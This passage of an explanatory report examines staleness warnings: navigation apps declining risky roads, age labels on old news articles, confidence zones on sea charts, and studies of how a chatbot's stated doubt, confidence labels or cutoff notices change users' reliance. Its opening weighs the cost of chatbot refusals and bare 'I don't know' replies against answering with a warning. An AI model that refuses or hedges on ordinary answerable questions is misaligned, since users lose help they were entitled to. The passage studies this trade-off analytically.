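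This is a strong argument against a fixed threshold of 0.9. But companies would need to know what users do after a refusal, and none of these studies tracked this. A refusal that names a good source probably does less harm than a bare "I don't know", because it raises q and saves the user some effort.

### Declining a road

When a navigation app declines to use a road that may be closed, the driver still gets a route, usually a longer one, and the app can calculate the delay. If the detour adds three minutes and meeting a barrier adds ten, the app should avoid the road when the chance of closure is above 30%.

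The threshold is far lower for a collapsed bridge without a barrier. Suppose one in 1,000 drivers sent to the gap would die, and a death again counts as a loss of $10 million. The expected loss is then $10,000 per driver. If three minutes of a driver's time is worth $1, the app should avoid the bridge when the chance of collapse is above one in 10,000. That is well below the 0.15% chance that a 28-day-old record is stale when 2% of records change each year. Most changes are harmless, but an app that treated every possible change as a missing bridge would avoid nearly all bridges.

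Old map records alone are a poor reason for a navigation app to avoid a road, since the detour may be no safer if its records are just as old. The app needs evidence about the particular road, such as a resident's report that the bridge has washed away.

An app that stops sending drivers over a bridge also loses the kind of evidence that might have revealed the Snow Creek collapse, because it can't count how many drivers reach the other side. If the report was false, the app may keep avoiding a sound bridge until somebody checks it. With 100 drivers a day, a three-minute detour wastes five hours of their time daily, so a two-hour inspection would save more time than it took within the first day.

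## Warnings that tell users information may be old

A system that is uncertain whether its information is current can still give the route or the answer with a staleness warning, which tells users that the information may be out of date. The table compares four kinds of warning, but the first and third don't mention the information's age.

| Warning | What triggers it | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up notice in a navigation device | The driver switches the device on | Pay attention to your surroundings |
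| Label on an old news article | The article reaches a set age, from 90 days to a year | The article's age or year |
| Zone of confidence on an electronic sea chart | The officer turns on the display | How accurate and complete the depth survey was |
| Cutoff notice in a chatbot | A standing message, or a question about something that may have changed | The answer may be wrong or out of date |

The start-up notice has the weakest evidence behind it. Lin and colleagues dismiss such notices, but they cite general guidelines on error messages rather than a test with drivers. They propose more specific warnings. For example, if a car's satellite position keeps differing slightly from the road on the map, the device could ask the driver to look around and confirm that the car is on a legal road. A device should also warn drivers when a route option may lead through unsafe country. One couple chose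 the "shortest path" across rural Nevada and spent 49 days stranded on a little-maintained road, where the husband died.

### Labels on old news articles

Almost every February, a 2013 Guardian article about horsemeat in supermarket products spread on Facebook again. *The Guardian's nifty old-article trick* (Nieman Lab, 2019) reports that readers found the article through a search, noticed the month and missed the year. The newspaper already had an age warning under the time stamp. In April 2019 it moved the warning above the headline and highlighted it in yellow, according to *The Guardian Combats Fake News With Improved Article Date Labels* (News Media Association, 2019). It also added the year to the pictures that appear when people share older articles on social media.

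The pictures seem to have had a large effect. Chris Moran, the Guardian editor responsible, told Poynter (2022), an American journalism institute, that the pictures essentially solved the problem overnight. He said the newspaper had not since seen a misleading spike in Facebook traffic to an old article. This is one publisher's before-and-after account, with no comparison group. The label may have worked partly by deterring people who hid the date on purpose. After the Christchurch mosque shootings in 2019, far-right pages had shared a five-year-old report of a church bombing in Pakistan as if it were new.

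Other publishers chose different triggers. The New York Times labels social media links to articles more than a year old, but not the articles themselves. The Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, labels articles after six months and uses keywords to exclude explainers and other pieces that stay useful. The Guardian labels only news, because Moran feared that a date on everything would lead readers to overlook it when it mattered most.

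Abril (2020) reported in *Facebook tackles a persistent problem* that Facebook users who click to share an article more than 90 days old get a message asking whether to continue. In August 2020 the company added a notice for links about COVID-19. Hegeman (2020) said in *Providing People With Additional Context About Content They Share* that the notice would show how recent the content was and where it came from. According to Meta's *Providing context on sensitive or misleading content*, posts from health authorities are exempt so that the notice doesn't slow credible information. The company gives no figure for how many people decide not to share.

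A label showing an article's age is easier to use than most staleness warnings. The publisher knows the date, and the reader's likely mistake is thinking the article is new, which the date alone corrects. A driver who learns that a map record is old still has to find out whether the road has changed, because old records are usually still right.

### Survey quality on sea charts

Parts of a sea chart may come from a modern sonar survey and others from scattered soundings. Electronic charts therefore divide the sea into zones of confidence, rated A1, A2, B, C or D from the best surveys to the worst, with U for areas nobody has assessed. A ship that extends 12 m below the surface would have 3 m to spare in water with a charted depth of 15 m if the chart were exact. In zone A1 the charted depth may be off by 0.5 m plus 1% of the depth, or 0.65 m, so the ship has at least 2.35 m to spare. In zone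 C it may be off by 2 m plus 5%, or 2.75 m, which leaves as little as 0.25 m. A hazard in zone C may also be up to 500 m from its charted position.

The International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), which coordinates the national chart offices, asked mariners in 2011 whether they used this information. Its *Summary Report on a Survey by the Data Quality Working Group* (2012) analyses 574 responses, about three quarters of them from people with more than ten years' experience. Of the 193 who answered the question about electronic charts, 149 (77%) said they did not use the zone display. On paper charts, where a small diagram shows the zones, 82 of 109 (75%) said they used it.

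The IHO concluded that mariners disliked the way electronic charts present the zones. That is plausible, because the officer has to switch the display on and it covers the chart with star symbols. But the question about paper charts went only to people who said their charts had a diagram, and people who notice a diagram are probably more likely to use it. Both figures are also self-reported.

Mariners who ignored the paper diagrams most often chose the explanation that they had travelled the route many times. Among those who wrote their own answer, the most common reason was "I trust that the charts are correct". Only 36% of those who tried to explain the note "Rep'd (1999)" gave a correct answer, although the strict marking required them to mention that nobody had confirmed the report. Two thirds of those asked said they had received too little training on data quality.

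The zones are also a poor guide to whether a chart is out of date. Their definitions include the survey's accuracy and coverage but not its age, and a sandbank can move after an excellent survey. Some paper charts have a source diagram with the year of each survey. The IHO working group recommended that future electronic charts reflect how data quality declines over time.

Chart makers have since looked for better symbols. *Data Quality Indicators for bathymetric data on ECDIS display* (2022), from the University of New Hampshire's mapping centre (UNH/CCOM), reports that the IHO's working group rejected the stars for the next chart standard. The centre tested five replacements on 94 professionals, mostly mariners. In the daytime display, patterns that used more lines or dots for worse data received 71% of first-place rankings. In a laboratory test, 26 students read the dots fastest and with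 the fewest errors. These tests show that people can read the symbols, but not that officers would choose safer routes because of them.

Officers might also be more willing to leave the display on if it covered less of the chart. Hydro International's *Improving Uncertainty Visualization in ENCs* describes a proposal from the German research institute Fraunhofer IGD to show data quality only along the planned route or near the ship. If the ship were travelling at 20 knots and its crew wanted 30 minutes to react, the marked area would have a radius of 10 nautical miles.

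### How stated doubt changes reliance on AI answers

Researchers have tested chatbot warnings more carefully, though mostly warnings about uncertainty in general. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four right and four wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers added these phrases at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

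| Measure | No doubt stated | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave a correct final answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

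Expressing doubt in the first person improved accuracy and reduced agreement, confidence and willingness to use the system, but it did not significantly change people's belief that the system was trustworthy. Expressing doubt impersonally had no significant effect on any of these measures compared with expressing no doubt.

The gain in accuracy depended on how often the AI was wrong. Participants without the AI found the right answer 74% of the time, while the AI was right 50% of the time, so encouraging people to do their own research was likely to help. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, this would have lowered accuracy unless people's own research was even better. Participants in the first-person group were about as accurate when the AI expressed no doubt (73.6%) as when it did (75.7%). They may have become more careful about every answer, which would help with an inaccurate system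 but waste time with an accurate one.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. A warning that lowers trust in every answer would probably help users when the answer is wrong and harm them when it is right.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Each experiment had only 25 people, so one person's choice moved a figure by four percentage points, but the gap between 4% and 96% is too wide to be chance. In its design guidance, Microsoft recommends expressing doubt in the first person, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and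 need to be tested with a product's actual users.

The largest recent experiment found smaller effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage, a list of sources or cautious wording, and others had no indicator. Confidence and source indicators slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought an answer was, but only until they learned whether it was right. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator.

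This disappearance matters less for outdated information, because users usually act before they learn that an answer was old. A more serious problem is that users interpret confidence ratings differently. In interviews with eight users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. Models often assign high confidence to outdated facts, so a high-confidence label could make a stale answer more convincing.

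Citing a source can also mislead users. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises experiments in which access to sources helped people spot wrong answers, but also evidence that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support an answer. Even a web page that fully supports an answer may be outdated.

None of these experiments tested a cutoff notice, and the nearest evidence is on standing disclaimers. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short advisory texts on finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer. Neither position nor bold type significantly changed how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. However, people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.26 for a banner at the top, so the question evidently did not measure influence well. Some participants took the disclaimer as a sign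 of honesty and trusted the text more.

A notice that gives a cutoff date could work better than a general warning about mistakes. A user who reads "My information ends in September 2024" can conclude that a country may have a new president but that the boiling point of water has not changed, whereas "I may make mistakes" applies equally to both facts. It is an open question whether users draw this distinction.

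### Why a notice on every trip stops working

Suppose one guided trip in 1,000 includes an outdated road segment. If a navigation app shows a notice on every trip, 999 of every 1,000 notices are unnecessary. A driver who makes 700 guided trips a year would see 700 notices a year and need one about every 17 months.

People probably stop reading such a notice because it gives them nothing to go on. By Bayes' rule, a warning changes the odds that the map is outdated by the factor

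P(warning | outdated) / P(warning | current)

A notice that always appears has a probability of 1 whether the map is right or wrong, so the factor is also 1 and the driver learns nothing new about today's route. A warning can be informative only if it appears more often when the map is wrong, so it has to stay off the screen on most other trips.

The ageing formula, 1 − e^(−λt), can help decide when to show a warning. Suppose a million trips each depend on one record. In 2% of trips, nobody has confirmed the record for three years, while in the rest it was confirmed a month ago. Independently, 5% of trips use a kind of record that changes at a rate of 5% a year, such as a road in a construction area, while the rest use records that change at 0.5% a year. About 1,000 trips would then use an outdated record. Suppose also that in 1% of the trips in each group, a mistake in the record could kill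 someone.

| When the app warns | Warnings per million trips | Warnings about records that are outdated | Share | Warnings per driver per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every trip | 1,000,000 | about 1,000 | 0.1% | 700 |
| Record is three years old | 20,000 | 420 | 2.1% | 14 |
| Record is of a fast-changing kind | 50,000 | 340 | 0.7% | 35 |
| Record is old and fast-changing | 1,000 | 140 | 14% | 0.7 |
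| Record is old or fast-changing, and a mistake could kill | 690 | 6 | 0.9% | 0.5 |

Warnings based on both age and rate of change are right about one time in seven, instead of one in 1,000. But they miss 86% of the outdated records, because most trips use records that are each very unlikely to have changed. The last rule is right less often, but it catches about six of the ten trips per million on which an outdated record could be deadly. A 0.9% chance of a missing bridge is worth a driver's attention, even though the same chance of a ten-minute detour isn't. Because the rule gives only one warning every two years, it also avoids the crowding that worried Google when regulators asked it to add railway crossings.

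To use such rules, a map company needs the date on which somebody last confirmed each record, not just the date of the last edit. It also needs to know how often different kinds of road change, which it could estimate from its past corrections. These estimates would be too low for quiet roads, where changes can go unreported for years. Finally, it needs to know how much harm a wrong record could cause, which depends, for example, on whether the road crosses a river or whether a stranded driver could get help.

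A resident's report is a better trigger for a warning than any of these, even if only half of such reports are true. It also allows a specific message, such as "a user reports that this bridge is missing".

Even well-targeted warnings help only if people act on them, which the commanders in the Minab case reportedly did not.

### Whether warnings shift responsibility to users

Critics can object that such warnings let a company keep an outdated record and leave the consequences to people who can't check it. A driver on a dark road can't check the condition of the bridge ahead, and a patient can't easily find out whether a later review has replaced the one a chatbot cites. Lin and colleagues argue that designers have a responsibility to help people avoid the errors that lead to navigation accidents, even though it's tempting to blame users. A company also has a reason to show a general notice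 even if nobody reads it, because it might cite the notice in its defence after an accident.

Sea charts show how much work a warning can leave to the user. To find out which hazards matter, a route planner has to extend each one by its position uncertainty and subtract the depth uncertainty from the charted depths. UNH/CCOM's *Innovative Approaches to Support Precision Navigation* describes software that does this calculation and displays the result. This seems much fairer than expecting every officer to interpret the zone categories, because the chart maker already has the numbers.

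Warnings can help because users often have the only fresh evidence. A driver can see a barrier that went up an hour ago, and a ship's officer can see a lighthouse in the wrong place. People who asked chatbots about Maduro's capture had often just read the news. A user who thinks the system is current may dismiss that evidence. One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed said that a confidence indicator would help them decide "how much research I should put in myself".

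This reply is convincing only when the user can act on the warning. A traveller can check a visa rule on a ministry's website in five minutes. A notice that maps may contain errors would have given Philip Paxson no reason to turn round, but a message that residents had reported the bridge missing probably would have.

The objection is strongest when a company knows enough to give a specific warning. If it can identify the 1,000 trips per million that depend on old, fast-changing records, it also knows which records its staff should check first. The warning is reasonable while they check, but much harder to defend if it is still there two years later.

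Users could also help check the information. If an app asks drivers whether a road is open after they have passed it or stopped safely, their answers can confirm or correct the record for the next driver. This would not make drivers responsible for the map, as long as the company acts on their reports.
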